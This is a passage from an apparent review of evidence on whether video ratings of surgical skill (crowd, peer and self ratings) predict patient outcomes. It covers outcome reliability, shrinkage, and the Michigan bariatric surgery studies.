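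Rabil, Jalfon and colleagues studied a programme that gave five urologists C-SATS scores, written comments from experts and feedback from local colleagues (*Association of Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills and Outcomes*, 2024). They compared 165 prostate removals during the programme with 144 from the year before. Sepsis and fluid collections in the pelvis became less common, with odds ratios of 0.07 and 0.09, but both confidence intervals ran from 0.01 to about 1. The study also had no separate comparison group, and the researchers examined other outcomes too. The crowd's GEARS scores did not improve, so even if the programme helped patients, the study provides little evidence that crowd scores predict outcomes.

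Ketel and colleagues had blood loss data for their eight operations. Blood loss correlated at −0.81 with the surgeons' scores and −0.39 with the crowd's, and only the confidence interval for the surgeons excluded zero. However, raters can see bleeding on a video, so their scores partly reflect blood loss, and it is not an independent outcome.

Surgeons' ratings can also fail to predict patient outcomes. Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues (2026), in *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes*, had at least two trained surgeons score each of 164 complex robotic operations on organs such as the stomach, liver and pancreas. The odds ratio for complications was 1.22 for each extra GEARS point, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.84. The scores clustered tightly around 20, which left little variation to predict with. The analysis also adjusted for operating time, which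 may have hidden part of the effect of skill if less skilled surgeons take longer. A null result in a crowd study might likewise have a cause other than its raters.

### What laypeople can see in an operation

The case for crowd ratings is strongest for smoothness and efficiency on simple tasks, where anyone can see a dropped object or a third attempt at the same stitch. The Michigan correlation of 0.74 for sewing extends this evidence to one step of a real operation. In the gullet operations, the crowd's efficiency scores were, as expected, lower when the operation took longer (a correlation of −0.34) and when the patient lost more blood (−0.54), although both intervals included zero. But these scores agreed little with the surgeons', with an intraclass correlation of 0.19.

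Agreement was even lower on tissue handling, where the intraclass correlation with the surgeons was −0.08. The crowd's scores had no relation to blood loss (a correlation of 0.02, against −0.46 for the surgeons). The differences between items could easily be due to chance, but laypeople would understandably struggle to judge tissue handling. How hard a surgeon can safely pull depends on the tissue, so a rater who can't tell fat from a blood vessel has to guess whether the force is appropriate.

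Judging whether the surgeon is in the right layer, or has chosen the right moment to cut, requires still more knowledge. The evidence that crowds cannot do this is indirect. Ketel and colleagues did not give the crowd their procedure-specific tool because they considered it too technical for laypeople. GEARS leaves out surgical and clinical judgement, as Butt and Augestad point out in *Educational value of surgical telementoring* (2021). Laverty and colleagues note that it has no item for the critical view of safety, the stage in a gallbladder removal when the surgeon has cleared enough tissue to be sure which structures to cut. A surgeon who skips this stage may finish sooner and look more efficient. A study of bile duct injuries would therefore need a different scale as well as raters who know the anatomy.

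## Choosing a patient outcome that can be measured reliably

Bile duct injury is among the worst results of a gallbladder operation, but it is so rare that most surgeons will have no case in a given year, whatever their skill, so a study comparing their injury rates would mostly compare zeros. Chance also affects the rates of more common complications, though less severely, because each surgeon's rate comes from a limited number of patients. Like video scores, these rates can be unreliable, and low reliability makes any relation between skill and outcomes look weaker than it is.

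### How chance affects a surgeon's rate

A surgeon with a long-run complication rate of 18 per cent will, on average, have about 12 patients with complications in 66 operations, but by chance the number could easily be 8 or 16, a rate of 12 or 24 per cent. If most surgeons' long-run rates fall within a narrower range than that, a ranking by observed rate will largely reflect luck.

The formula for the reliability of the rates is much like the one for video scores:

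reliability = variance between surgeons ÷ (variance between surgeons + p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the event rate as a proportion, and n is the number of operations per surgeon. The variance between surgeons is the variance in their long-run rates, and p(1 − p) ÷ n is the variance added by chance.

Suppose the average rate is 18 per cent and surgeons' long-run rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The variance between surgeons is 0.03 squared, or 0.0009. With 66 operations each, chance adds 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 66, or about 0.0022, to this variance, and the reliability is 0.0009 ÷ 0.0031, or about 0.29. With 500 operations each, chance adds about 0.0003, and the reliability rises to 0.75. With 26 operations, the number of colectomies per surgeon in an Illinois video study discussed below, the reliability would be 0.14.

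Deaths are a much less reliable measure. If 1 per cent of patients die and surgeons' long-run death rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the reliability at 66 operations is about 0.06. *Physician Practice Pattern Variations in Common Clinical Scenarios*, a comparison of American doctors, treats reliability above 0.7 as high and 0.4 to 0.7 as acceptable. Reaching 0.7 would take about 2,600 operations, or 26 years' work for a surgeon who does 100 a year.

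The formula uses the spread of surgeons' long-run complication rates, which is smaller than the spread of their observed rates. In the invented study of forty surgeons described earlier, each surgeon had 100 patients, and the observed rates averaged 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 4 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 3 points. Subtracting the variances (16 − 9 = 7) gives a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for the long-run rates and a reliability of 7 ÷ 16, or 0.44. Using the observed 4 points in the formula would wrongly give 0.64. Differences in case mix, which are neither chance nor skill, also inflate the spread.

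### What this does to a skill study

The correlation that a study observes between skill scores and complication rates is, on average:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the rates)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, ignoring the minus sign. If the reliability is 0.8 for the video scores and 0.29 for the complication rates, the study will find a correlation of about 0.29. Skill would then seem to account for about 8 per cent of the differences between surgeons' complication rates, when it actually accounts for 36 per cent of the differences between their long-run rates.

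The study also needs many more surgeons. About 20 would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, but the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.29 requires about 90. If the researchers used death as the outcome, at the 1 per cent rate above, the expected correlation would fall to 0.13 and they would need roughly 480 surgeons.

Better video ratings cannot make up for an unreliable outcome. In this example, perfect skill scores would raise the observed correlation only from 0.29 to 0.32. Following each surgeon for 500 operations instead of 66 would raise it to 0.47, with no change to the ratings. A team with money for either more raters or longer follow-up should calculate the expected correlation for each option before choosing.

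Researchers can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root in the formula. This corrects the estimate but adds no information. With forty surgeons, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.29 runs from about −0.02 to 0.55. After the correction it runs from −0.05 to 1.15, even though no correlation can exceed 1. The correction also assumes that errors in the scores are unrelated to errors in the outcomes, which is false if raters know which patients did badly.

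### What real caseloads allow

The earliest warnings concerned hospitals, which have more patients than any one of their surgeons. Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004), in *Surgical Mortality as an Indicator of Hospital Quality*, calculated how many operations a hospital would need to detect a doubled death rate. For coronary bypass, a hospital needed 219 operations, and 90 per cent of hospitals did that many. For hip replacement, where deaths are rare, it needed 2,668, and fewer than 1 per cent did that many. Pancreatic resection is far more dangerous, but so few patients have it that only 2 per cent of hospitals did enough.

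In June 2013 the National Health Service in England began to publish death rates for individual surgeons. Kate Walker and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) asked whether the rates could be used to identify poor surgeons. They defined poor performance as twice the national death rate and tested each surgeon at the 5 per cent significance level (2 Minute Medicine, *Low statistical power leads to false reassurance when examining surgical outcomes*). Bowel cancer surgeons typically did about 10 of the relevant operations a year and heart surgeons about 100, according to LSHTM's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013). Bowel cancer surgeons would have needed to do ten times as many operations for the test to detect even six in ten of the poor performers.

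Pooling several years of data helps, but not enough. Over three years, about three-quarters of heart and hip fracture surgeons had done enough operations, but only 17 per cent of bowel cancer surgeons and 9 per cent of those who remove the gullet or stomach had. Over five years, the last two figures rose to about a third. A long period also mixes a surgeon's present skill with past skill, as the researchers acknowledged in comments to the medical news site Healio (2013). This is a particular problem for video studies, because the recording may date from the last month of a five-year record.

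Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, also tested whether published British figures could identify surgeons with high death rates. The median colon cancer surgeon did 55 operations over three years, and 3 per cent of patients nationally died within 90 days. At that number of operations, a surgeon needs seven deaths to cross the upper limit on the usual chart. A surgeon whose true death rate is 9 per cent, three times the national figure, would have about five on average, so the chart would catch only about one in five such surgeons. For thyroid and weight-loss surgery, even a whole career would probably include too few operations to give a good chance of detecting a death rate five times the average. Across six types of operation and more than 3,000 surgeons' results, the published data marked only one surgeon as unacceptable, but one would expect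 that from a test this weak even if there were many poor surgeons.

Complication rates distinguish between surgeons more reliably than death rates do, given enough operations. In *Profiling Individual Surgeon Performance Using Information from a High-Quality Clinical Registry*, Hall, Huffman and colleagues (2015) analysed almost 40,000 operations by 197 surgeons, about 200 each. The data came from the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP), a registry that the American College of Surgeons runs under strict rules for data collection. Overall complications within 30 days distinguished surgeons best, and deaths worst. They found surgeons with unusual rates of complications and of wound infection, but none with an unusual death rate.

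Most surgeons in such a registry have far fewer than 200 recorded operations. Between 2014 and 2016, NSQIP recorded about 123,000 operations by 2,724 surgeons at 51 Illinois hospitals, but the median surgeon had only 17. Median reliability was below 0.1 for all seven outcomes, and only 11 surgeons stood out for their overall complication rate. A video study that recruits surgeons without checking their caseloads could easily end up with outcome data this unreliable.

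### The surgeon's share and the hospital's

A rate can also be reliable but depend little on the surgeon, because patients of the same surgeon share nurses, protocols and an intensive care unit. In *Variation in outcomes after metabolic bariatric surgery*, Bruinsma, Nienhuijs and colleagues (2025) separated the influence of surgeons from that of hospitals for 30,610 Dutch patients who had weight-loss surgery under 144 surgeons in 19 hospitals. Surgeons accounted for 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of the total variation, depending on the outcome, and hospitals for 2.7 to 15.2 per cent.

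Even a small percentage for surgeons can reflect a meaningful difference between them, because most of the total is unpredictable variation between individual patients. For severe complications, the surgeons' share was 1.2 per cent, which corresponds to roughly 20 per cent higher odds for a surgeon one standard deviation worse than average. In an operation with an 18 per cent complication rate, the same spread in odds would amount to about 3 percentage points, the value assumed in the example above.

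The Dutch result may not apply to operations with less standardized care. Dutch hospitals must do at least 200 weight-loss operations a year and have at least two dedicated surgeons, which probably narrows the differences between surgeons. In emergency repair of a torn aorta in Britain, surgeons accounted for more of the variation in deaths than hospitals did, according to *Determinants of outcomes following surgery for type A acute aortic dissection*.

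Analysts can adjust for differences between hospitals by comparing each surgeon mainly with local colleagues. But Hall and colleagues found that this penalizes surgeons at good hospitals and favours those at poor ones. If a hospital has good results because it hires skilled surgeons, the adjustment removes part of the effect that researchers are trying to measure. Without the adjustment, they may attribute the benefits of good ward care to the surgeon's skill. Researchers who have several surgeons at each hospital can report results with and without the adjustment.

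### Shrinkage and what it hides

Registries often publish rates after an adjustment called shrinkage, which pulls each observed rate toward the average:

adjusted rate = reliability × observed rate + (1 − reliability) × average rate

*Ranking Hospitals on Surgical Mortality* (Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer, 2010) gives the example of a hospital with two deaths in ten pancreatic resections, where the national death rate is 5 per cent. If the reliability is 0.15, the hospital's observed rate of 20 per cent is adjusted to about 7 per cent. Surgeons' rates can be adjusted in the same way. In the example with an 18 per cent average, a surgeon with complications in 27 per cent of 66 operations gets an adjusted rate of about 21 per cent. A surgeon with the same observed rate over 500 operations gets about 25 per cent, because luck is a less likely explanation over more operations.

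Shrinkage makes forecasts more accurate, especially for rare operations. Dimick and colleagues ranked American hospitals by their death rates after pancreatic resection in 2003 and 2004, then followed them for two more years. The best fifth of hospitals by unadjusted rates had a later death rate of 7.6 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for the best fifth by shrunken rates. Of the 428 hospitals ranked best by unadjusted rates, 403 had recorded no deaths, mostly because they had done few operations. After shrinkage, all but 16 of those 403 moved to the middle of the ranking. In an earlier analysis that MDedge's *Hospital mortality reports are not always best measure* describes, hospitals without deaths had a later death rate of 11.2 per cent after pancreatic cancer surgery, compared with 8.7 per cent at other hospitals.

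Shrinkage makes poor surgeons who operate rarely look closer to average than they are. A surgeon whose true complication rate is 24 per cent, two standard deviations above the average, will on average have an adjusted rate below 20 per cent after 66 operations. The method treats providers as average until their data show otherwise, but in high-risk surgery those with few operations tend to have worse results. *Composite Measures For Predicting Surgical Mortality In The Hospital* (Dimick, Staiger and colleagues, 2009) combined death rates with the number of operations, and the combination predicted later deaths better than either measure alone. This suits a patient choosing a hospital. In a skill study, however, it could create a spurious correlation between skill and outcomes, because busy surgeons might score higher on video and would also receive lower adjusted rates just for operating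 more often.

Shrinkage also does not correct a weakened correlation. If every surgeon has the same number of operations, it multiplies each surgeon's difference from the average by the same factor, so the correlation stays the same. However, it makes the effect look smaller. With a reliability of 0.29, a real difference of 3 percentage points between high and low scorers would appear as 0.9 points in the adjusted rates. Researchers can avoid this by analysing individual patients' results in one model, with the surgeon's skill score as a predictor and a separate term for each surgeon's remaining difference from the average. The model then gives more weight to surgeons with more patients without first shrinking their rates.

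### Comparing the possible outcomes

Harrison and colleagues recommend choosing outcomes that are common and meaningful to patients, and using rare events mainly to compare hospitals. In a skill study, the outcome should also depend on what the surgeon's hands do, and few outcomes meet all three conditions.

| Outcome | Frequency | Closeness to technique | Meaning to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any complication | High in major surgery | Mixed; includes problems such as pneumonia | Ranges from trivial to grave |
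| Reoperation | Usually a few per cent | Fairly close, but depends on the decision to operate again | High |
| Leak from a bowel join | About 6 per cent after keyhole colon surgery | Close, though blood supply and general health matter too | High |
| Incontinence after prostate removal | Common at first, less so after a year | Fairly close, but age and earlier symptoms matter | High |
| Operating time | Available for every operation | Close, but depends on difficulty and teaching | Low in itself |
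| Near misses on video | Often several per operation | Very close | Uncertain |

**Composite complications** count any patient who has at least one event on a list. Their main advantage is that they are more common than any single event on the list. *Health-care expenditures are less for minimally invasive than open colectomy* reports that, among patients who had keyhole or robotic colon cancer surgery without later chemotherapy, 20.5 per cent had some complication and 6.4 per cent had a leak. If the standard deviation between surgeons is one-sixth of the average rate for both outcomes, reaching a reliability of 0.7 takes about 330 operations for each surgeon when measuring any complication and about 1,230 when measuring leaks.

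But surgeons may differ more on leaks, because a leak depends more directly on how they operate. If the standard deviation of surgeons' leak rates were a third of the average rate, about 310 operations would be enough, slightly fewer than when the outcome is any complication. A pilot study or registry can show which assumption is closer to the truth. Adding events to a composite outcome makes it more frequent, but also makes surgeons look more alike if the new events have little to do with surgery.

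A composite outcome can be a poor measure of surgical skill if one of its components depends more on the hospital than on the surgeon. The "textbook outcome" in the Dutch study requires a patient to have no complications, no readmission and a stay of less than three days. Surgeons accounted for only 0.5 per cent of the variation in it, the lowest share of any outcome in the study. A likely reason is that it includes length of stay, where hospitals accounted for 15.2 per cent of the variation and surgeons for 0.6 per cent. Discharge depends heavily on local protocols, so surgeons with identical technique can have very different results.

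**Reoperation** had the highest surgeon share in the same data, at 1.5 per cent. It is easy to count and matters to patients. But one surgeon may take a patient back to the operating room for a small leak that another would treat with a drain and antibiotics, so a cautious surgeon can look worse. Counting either a drain or a reoperation as a serious complication reduces this problem.

Leaks need a careful definition. A hospital that scans every patient with a fever will find more small leaks than one that waits for other symptoms. The people who decide whether a leak occurred should not know the surgeon's skill score.

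Continence matters greatly to men after prostate surgery, but measuring it requires patients to answer questionnaires months later. Knee replacement shows the difficulties with such outcomes. The New Zealand Joint Registry sends the Oxford score, a questionnaire about pain and function, to a random sample of patients six months after surgery. In *Do patient-reported outcome scores better identify outlier surgical practice*, Lingard, Frampton and Hooper (2025) compared 216 surgeons' average scores with how often their patients needed part of the new joint replaced (revision) within two years. The correlation was only −0.16. Nine surgeons had unusually poor questionnaire scores and four had unusually high revision rates, but only one was in both groups.

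The low correlation does not prove that the questionnaire and the replacement rate measure different things. The median surgeon had only 21 completed questionnaires, and only about 1 per cent of joints needed another operation within two years, so chance must have weakened the correlation considerably. The registry also had no scores from before surgery, so a surgeon whose patients started with worse knees could look less successful. A continence study needs questionnaires from before and after the operation, and a high response rate from every surgeon's patients.

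**Operating time** gives far more reliable averages because every operation supplies a number instead of a yes or no. The patient-to-patient variance replaces p(1 − p) in the formula. If surgeons' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 20 minutes and one surgeon's operations have a standard deviation of 40 minutes, twenty operations give a reliability of 400 ÷ (400 + 1,600 ÷ 20), or 0.83. *Association of surgeon and hospital volume with short-term outcomes*, a nationwide study of robotic prostate removal, fits this pattern. Surgeons in the study differed widely in operating time and blood loss but less in readmissions.

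A faster operation is not necessarily better for the patient. *Hospital versus individual surgeon's performance in laparoscopic hysterectomy* found that operating time fell with experience over a surgeon's first 100 keyhole removals of the womb, but complications did not. If a study finds that skill scores predict only operating time, it has shown that the scores reflect efficiency, which raters can already see on the video. Operating time is still useful alongside a patient outcome, because a study that finds scores related to neither is more likely to have a problem with its scores than one that finds them related to time but not to complications.

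**Near misses** are events that could have harmed the patient but did not, such as a cut close to the bile duct or a small tear that the surgeon repairs at once. They are common enough to count in a few operations and are directly connected to technique. But separate evidence is needed to show whether surgeons with more near misses also injure more patients. Like blood loss, near misses are visible to the raters who score the video, so they should be counted in different operations from those used for the skill scores.

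## Video ratings and complications in bariatric surgery

The best-known evidence that ratings of operative video predict complications comes from weight-loss (bariatric) surgery in Michigan. About 40 hospitals there belong to the Michigan Bariatric Surgery Collaborative, which records their patients' results in a shared, externally audited registry. Between 2013 and 2020, researchers from the collaborative published one study that found a strong link between skill ratings and patient outcomes, and several follow-ups that found a weaker link or none. The follow-ups use the same registry, and some use the same surgeons and ratings, so they are not independent tests of the first study. But they do show whether the link holds for other outcomes and operations among much the same surgeons.

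### The gastric bypass study of 2013

In a gastric bypass, the surgeon closes off the top of the stomach to form a small pouch and connects the pouch to the small intestine. In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) studied 20 surgeons who performed keyhole gastric bypasses. Each surgeon submitted one video as representative of their work. At least ten other bariatric surgeons, who did not know whose operation they were watching, scored each video on a modified OSATS, from 1 for the skill of a surgeon in training to 5 for that of a master surgeon. They rated gentleness, tissue exposure, instrument handling, time and motion, flow of the operation and overall technical skill, according to the University of Michigan's *Study examines surgical skill and weight loss surgery success*. A later review, *Supporting laparoscopic general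 surgery training with digital technology*, notes that the raters watched edited recordings.

The registry supplied results for 10,343 patients. Grüter and colleagues list leaks, bleeding, infection, obstruction, blood clots, and heart, lung and kidney problems among the complications. The surgeons' average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers adjusted complication rates for patients' risk and compared the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons with the highest-rated quarter.

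| Outcome | Lowest-rated quarter | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Death | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Reoperation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmission | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Operating time | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

The difference in complications corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.1. Birkmeyer and colleagues called their findings preliminary, but in its announcement on Medical Xpress (2013), the university went further and suggested using similar methods to recertify surgeons and to help hospitals decide who may perform specific procedures.

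### Five surgeons in each group

The table compares ten of the 20 surgeons, the quarter with the lowest scores and the quarter with the highest. The researchers reported a P value below 0.001 for complications, meaning that a difference this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand studies if the two groups did not really differ. A comparison of ten surgeons can't easily produce a value that small. Even if every low scorer had a higher complication rate than every high scorer, a test that uses only the order of the surgeons' rates could not give a P value below 0.008, because 2 of the 252 ways to divide ten surgeons into two groups of five separate the rates that completely. A smaller value must depend on the number of patients or on an assumption about how surgeons' rates are spread.

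The difference in complications would probably still be significant under a stricter analysis. If the surgeons' rates within each group had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the difference of 9.3 points would run from about 3.5 to 15. This is good evidence that the groups differ, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much. The evidence on reoperations is weaker, because the difference of 1.8 points would stop being significant if the standard deviation within groups were more than about 1.2 points.

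The difference in death rates is very weak evidence because it rests on so few deaths. *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety* reports that the low-rated surgeons did 53 bypasses a year and the high-rated ones 157. If the other surgeons fell about halfway between, the rates would represent about three deaths among the low-rated surgeons' patients and two among the high-rated surgeons' patients. If each quarter of the surgeons had treated a quarter of the patients, the counts would be about seven and one. Either way, one more death among the high-rated surgeons' patients would have raised their rate by half or more.

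John Birkmeyer, who led the study, told Reames (2013) in *Technical Skill and Surgical Outcomes* that recruiting surgeons was the hardest part of the work, and he credited years of earlier collaboration for the 20 who took part. He also said that neither fellowship training nor years in practice explained the differences in skill, and he attributed this to surgeons reaching a plateau by their mid-forties. But with 20 surgeons, the study could have missed a moderate effect of either.

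In a letter to the editor, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, Dlouhy, Rao and colleagues (2014) accepted that the finding may be true of keyhole bypass but doubted that it would hold for other types of surgery, because bypass technique is fairly standard. Birkmeyer had already told Reames that only further studies could show how far the result applies to other specialties. The collaborative's follow-up studies soon gave a partial answer, but they covered only bariatric surgery.

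### Weight loss one year later

Gastric bypass is meant to reduce weight and clear up the illnesses that come with obesity. Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016), in *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, compared the 20 surgeons' ratings with one-year registry results for 3,631 of their patients. Patients of the top-rated quarter of surgeons had lost 67.2 per cent of their excess weight, and patients of the bottom quarter 68.5 per cent. High blood pressure and sleep apnoea had resolved about equally often in both groups. Mathias (2016), in *Bariatric surgeon skill not linked to late outcomes*, reports that quality of life was also similar, at 0.84 against 0.83.

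Diabetes resolved more often in the patients of the lowest-rated surgeons (78.8 per cent against 72.8 per cent, P = 0.01). This was probably due to chance, a difference between the patients, or a difference in who came back for follow-up, rather than to less skilful surgery. The 2013 difference in deaths also had a P value of 0.01, and it deserves the same suspicion even though it was in the expected direction.

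The weight-loss result does limited damage to the 2013 study, because skill could affect complications without affecting weight loss. Weight loss depends on the new anatomy and on what the patient eats, and a surgeon can construct the same anatomy neatly or roughly. The result also slightly weakens the objection that the top-rated surgeons had fewer complications simply because they attracted healthier or more motivated patients. Such patients might also have been expected to lose more weight, but the top-rated surgeons' patients did not.

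### From bypass ratings to sleeve results

Sleeve gastrectomy overtook the bypass as the most common weight-loss operation in the United States. The surgeon staples along the length of the stomach to form a narrow tube and removes the rest, with no new connection to the bowel. In *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) asked whether the 20 surgeons' bypass ratings predicted how their sleeve patients fared.

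Surgeons with higher video ratings did not have lower complication rates in sleeve operations. The rates were 5.7 per cent for the five top-rated surgeons, 6.4 per cent for the ten in the middle and 5.5 per cent for the bottom five. According to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News (2016), there were nearly 7,700 sleeve operations, and the reoperation rate was 1.1 per cent in every group. The bottom group's patients had the lowest readmission rate, at 3.1 per cent.

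The surgeons rated highest on their bypass videos were faster at sleeve gastrectomy, taking 76 minutes compared with 88 for the bottom group. They also did more than twice as many bariatric operations a year (240 compared with 105), so their speed may owe more to practice than to the skill raters saw in the videos.

### Rating the sleeve operation itself

Oliver Varban told Reuters that a bypass demands more sewing and a sleeve more dissection, so each operation needs its own rating. His group had been collecting sleeve videos since 2015. For *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019), 25 surgeons each submitted an unedited recording of a representative operation. Peers judged that the surgeons differed in skill, with average ratings from 2.73 to 4.60, nearly as wide a range as for the bypass.

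The ratings did not correlate significantly with overall complication rates within 30 days (coefficient 0.213, P = 0.303). If the sign is printed correctly, better-rated surgeons had slightly more complications. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.56, so these data are compatible with at most a weak protective effect.

Surgeons rated in the top quarter had lower rates of some specific complications than those in the bottom quarter. Bleeding occurred in 0.85 per cent of their patients against 1.27 per cent, obstruction in 0.13 against 0.30 per cent, and reoperation in 0.24 against 0.92 per cent. These differences are compatible with the null result for total complications. The differences in bleeding and obstruction add up to about 0.6 percentage points. If the total complication rate is near the 6 per cent of the earlier sleeve study, most complications are of other kinds,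 and a difference of 0.6 points is easy to miss.

The top and bottom quarters of the 25 surgeons contain only about six each. With groups that small, a test based on the order of the surgeons' rates can't give a P value below 0.002. The published value for reoperation is below 0.0001, so it depends heavily on the number of patients. The two groups also used different techniques. Among the top-rated surgeons, 83.3 per cent (presumably five out of six) buttressed the staple line, which means reinforcing it with strips of material, and the same percentage checked their work with an endoscope. None of the bottom group did either. The top group's lower rate of bleeding may therefore reflect the reinforced staple line rather than better handling of tissue.

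### Technique as distinct from skill

Two further studies examined surgeons' technique in the sleeve operation. In *Assessing variation in technique for sleeve gastrectomy based on outcomes of surgeons*, Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019) ranked 30 surgeons by complications and by weight loss across 7,023 operations, then compared the equipment and methods of those at the top and bottom. They found few differences. However, the surgeons with the highest leak rates used buttressing more often than those with the lowest (85.7 against 40.0 per cent), although it was the one technique associated with high skill ratings and less bleeding in the study of ratings. The researchers concluded that variation in technique has minimal effect on outcomes.

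That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The surgeons' rankings were probably mostly noise, and studying surgeons who ranked well mainly by luck can't show what causes good results. Their rates of surgical complications ranged from 0 to 4.32 per cent, but chance alone could produce a similar spread, because the average surgeon had only 234 operations. If 30 identical surgeons each did 234 operations with a true complication rate of 2 per cent, the luckiest would probably have no complications or one, and the unluckiest nine or ten, a rate of about 4 per cent.

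In *Peer Assessment of Operative Videos with Sleeve Gastrectomy to Determine Optimal Operative Technique*, Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2020) started with the video instead. At least ten peers rated how well each of 30 surgeons carried out nine manoeuvres, such as freeing the upper part of the stomach, placing the stapler and setting the width of the sleeve. Each surgeon's score was the percentage of manoeuvres that the raters judged optimal, and scores ranged from 49.1% to 82.9%.

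Surgical complications affected 1.54 per cent of patients treated by surgeons in the top quarter and 2.75 per cent of those treated by surgeons in the bottom quarter, a difference of about one complication per 83 operations. The odds ratio was 0.56, with a confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.88. The odds ratios for bleeding and reoperation were 0.49 and 0.40. Each quarter again holds only seven or eight surgeons, so the intervals may be too narrow.

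A procedure-specific score seems to predict complications after sleeve gastrectomy somewhat better than a general one, plausibly because a sleeve stapled too tightly can obstruct even if the surgeon moves smoothly. But the two results are hard to compare, because the positive result is for surgical complications and the null result with the general scale was for all complications. Higher scores on the general scale were also associated with less bleeding and fewer reoperations. Scoring the same videos both ways and testing both scores against the same outcome would show which is the better predictor.

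### Surgeons' ratings of themselves

Twenty-five surgeons also scored their own sleeve videos. In *Evaluating the Impact of Surgeon Self-Awareness by Comparing Self vs Peer Ratings*, Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2020) divided each surgeon's self-rating by the peers' rating. On average, the six surgeons with the highest ratios rated themselves about 58 per cent higher than their peers did, and the six with the lowest ratios rated themselves slightly lower. The two groups had similar complication rates after sleeve operations. After gastric bypass, leaks occurred in 0.65 per cent of patients in the high-ratio group and 0.27 per cent in the low-ratio group.

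The researchers took this to suggest that surgeons with poor self-awareness have worse results in complex operations and may benefit from coaching. A simpler explanation is that the leaks may come from lower skill alone. The peers' rating is the denominator of the ratio, so a low peer rating raises the ratio, and the surgeons who overrated themselves did have lower peer ratings (2.98 against 3.79). Separating the two explanations would require comparing surgeons with the same peer rating but different self-ratings.

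On the simpler reading, the study is also relevant to whether ratings from one operation predict outcomes in another. Bypass ratings had not predicted sleeve complications, but here some aspect of the sleeve ratings was associated with bypass leaks. This is one significant result among several comparisons, and it concerns only twelve surgeons. If they did equal shares of the 12,888 bypasses, the difference was perhaps 20 leaks against 8.

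### Why bypass and sleeve gave different answers

Statistical weakness accounts for part of the pattern. With 25 surgeons, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is above about 0.53, and complications are rarer after a sleeve, which makes each surgeon's rate less reliable. The sleeve studies could therefore easily miss a modest relation, but they were less likely to miss one as large as the bypass study reported. If the low-rated surgeons had also had three times the top group's odds of complications after a sleeve, their rate would have been about 16 per cent, but it was 5.5 per cent. Even if surgeons' sleeve rates within each group had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the confidence interval for the difference between the bottom and top groups would run only from about −3 to 3 points. Rare complications and small groups make the estimated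 difference less precise, but they don't bias it towards zero.

Varban's explanation, that skill is specific to a procedure, fits the finding that bypass ratings did not predict sleeve results. It fits the next study less well, because peers rated the sleeve itself and their ratings still did not predict the overall rate of sleeve complications. A direct test would have the same surgeons submit several videos of both operations. If each surgeon's ratings for the two operations agreed closely, procedure-specific skill could not explain the different results.

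The difficulty of the operation is a more likely explanation. Surgeons differed visibly in how they did a sleeve and greatly in how long they took, but rough handling may do less harm in an operation with no join to the bowel. Justin Dimick, one of the Michigan researchers, told Knowable Magazine that ratings may have little or no relationship to outcomes for less complicated operations. The self-rating study is consistent with this, since outcomes in its two groups differed after bypass but not after sleeve.

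A small study from outside Michigan suggests that little about one patient's recovery can be predicted from a video of a sleeve operation. According to DuCoin (2025), Ballo, Profant and colleagues showed bariatric surgeons videos of 25 robotic sleeve operations, 13 of which had led to a complication, and asked them to predict which ones had. The surgeons were right 47.3 per cent of the time, whereas answering "complication" for every video would have scored 52 per cent. They did best on narrowing of the sleeve, at 50 per cent, perhaps because the sleeve's shape is visible on screen. A surgeon's general tendency to cause complications could still show up over many operations, even if a single complication does not.

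The sleeve results are also some evidence against another explanation for the bypass result, that low-rated surgeons worked in worse hospitals. That explanation is plausible, since AHRQ PSNet's *Safety culture and complications after bariatric surgery* describes a survey of 22 Michigan hospitals in which those with a stronger safety culture had significantly fewer serious complications. But poor nursing or teamwork should harm sleeve patients too, and the surgeons with low bypass ratings had no more sleeve complications than the others. Hospital differences could still explain the bypass result if bypass patients depend more on good care after surgery, or if the hospitals had improved by the time sleeves became common.

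The first estimate may instead have been too high, and there are good reasons to think so. A correlation across 20 surgeons is significant only if it is at least 0.44. If the true correlation were 0.3, every significant result from a study of that size would overstate it by nearly half or more. The bypass effect is also larger than other data suggest. An odds ratio of 3.1 between the top and bottom quarters of surgeons implies that a surgeon one standard deviation less skilled than another has about 55 per cent higher odds of a complication. In the Dutch registry described earlier, a surgeon one standard deviation worse than average, for any reason, had about 20 per cent higher odds of a severe complication. Dutch surgeons may be more alike, but for the Michigan estimate to be right, skill alone would have to produce more than twice the spread there that all causes together produced in the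 Netherlands.

None of the follow-ups repeated the bypass analysis with new surgeons, which would show how much the first estimate should shrink. Technical skill probably affects complications after gastric bypass, but by less than the published threefold difference. It probably matters less after a sleeve gastrectomy because less can go wrong. A repeat study would need more surgeons than the original to reliably detect a smaller effect. The Michigan figures would fit a correlation of about 0.6 between skill scores and complication rates if the rates had a standard deviation of 6 points across surgeons, and 20 surgeons are roughly enough to detect that. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study of 20 surgeons has about one chance in four of detecting it, and about 85 surgeons are needed.

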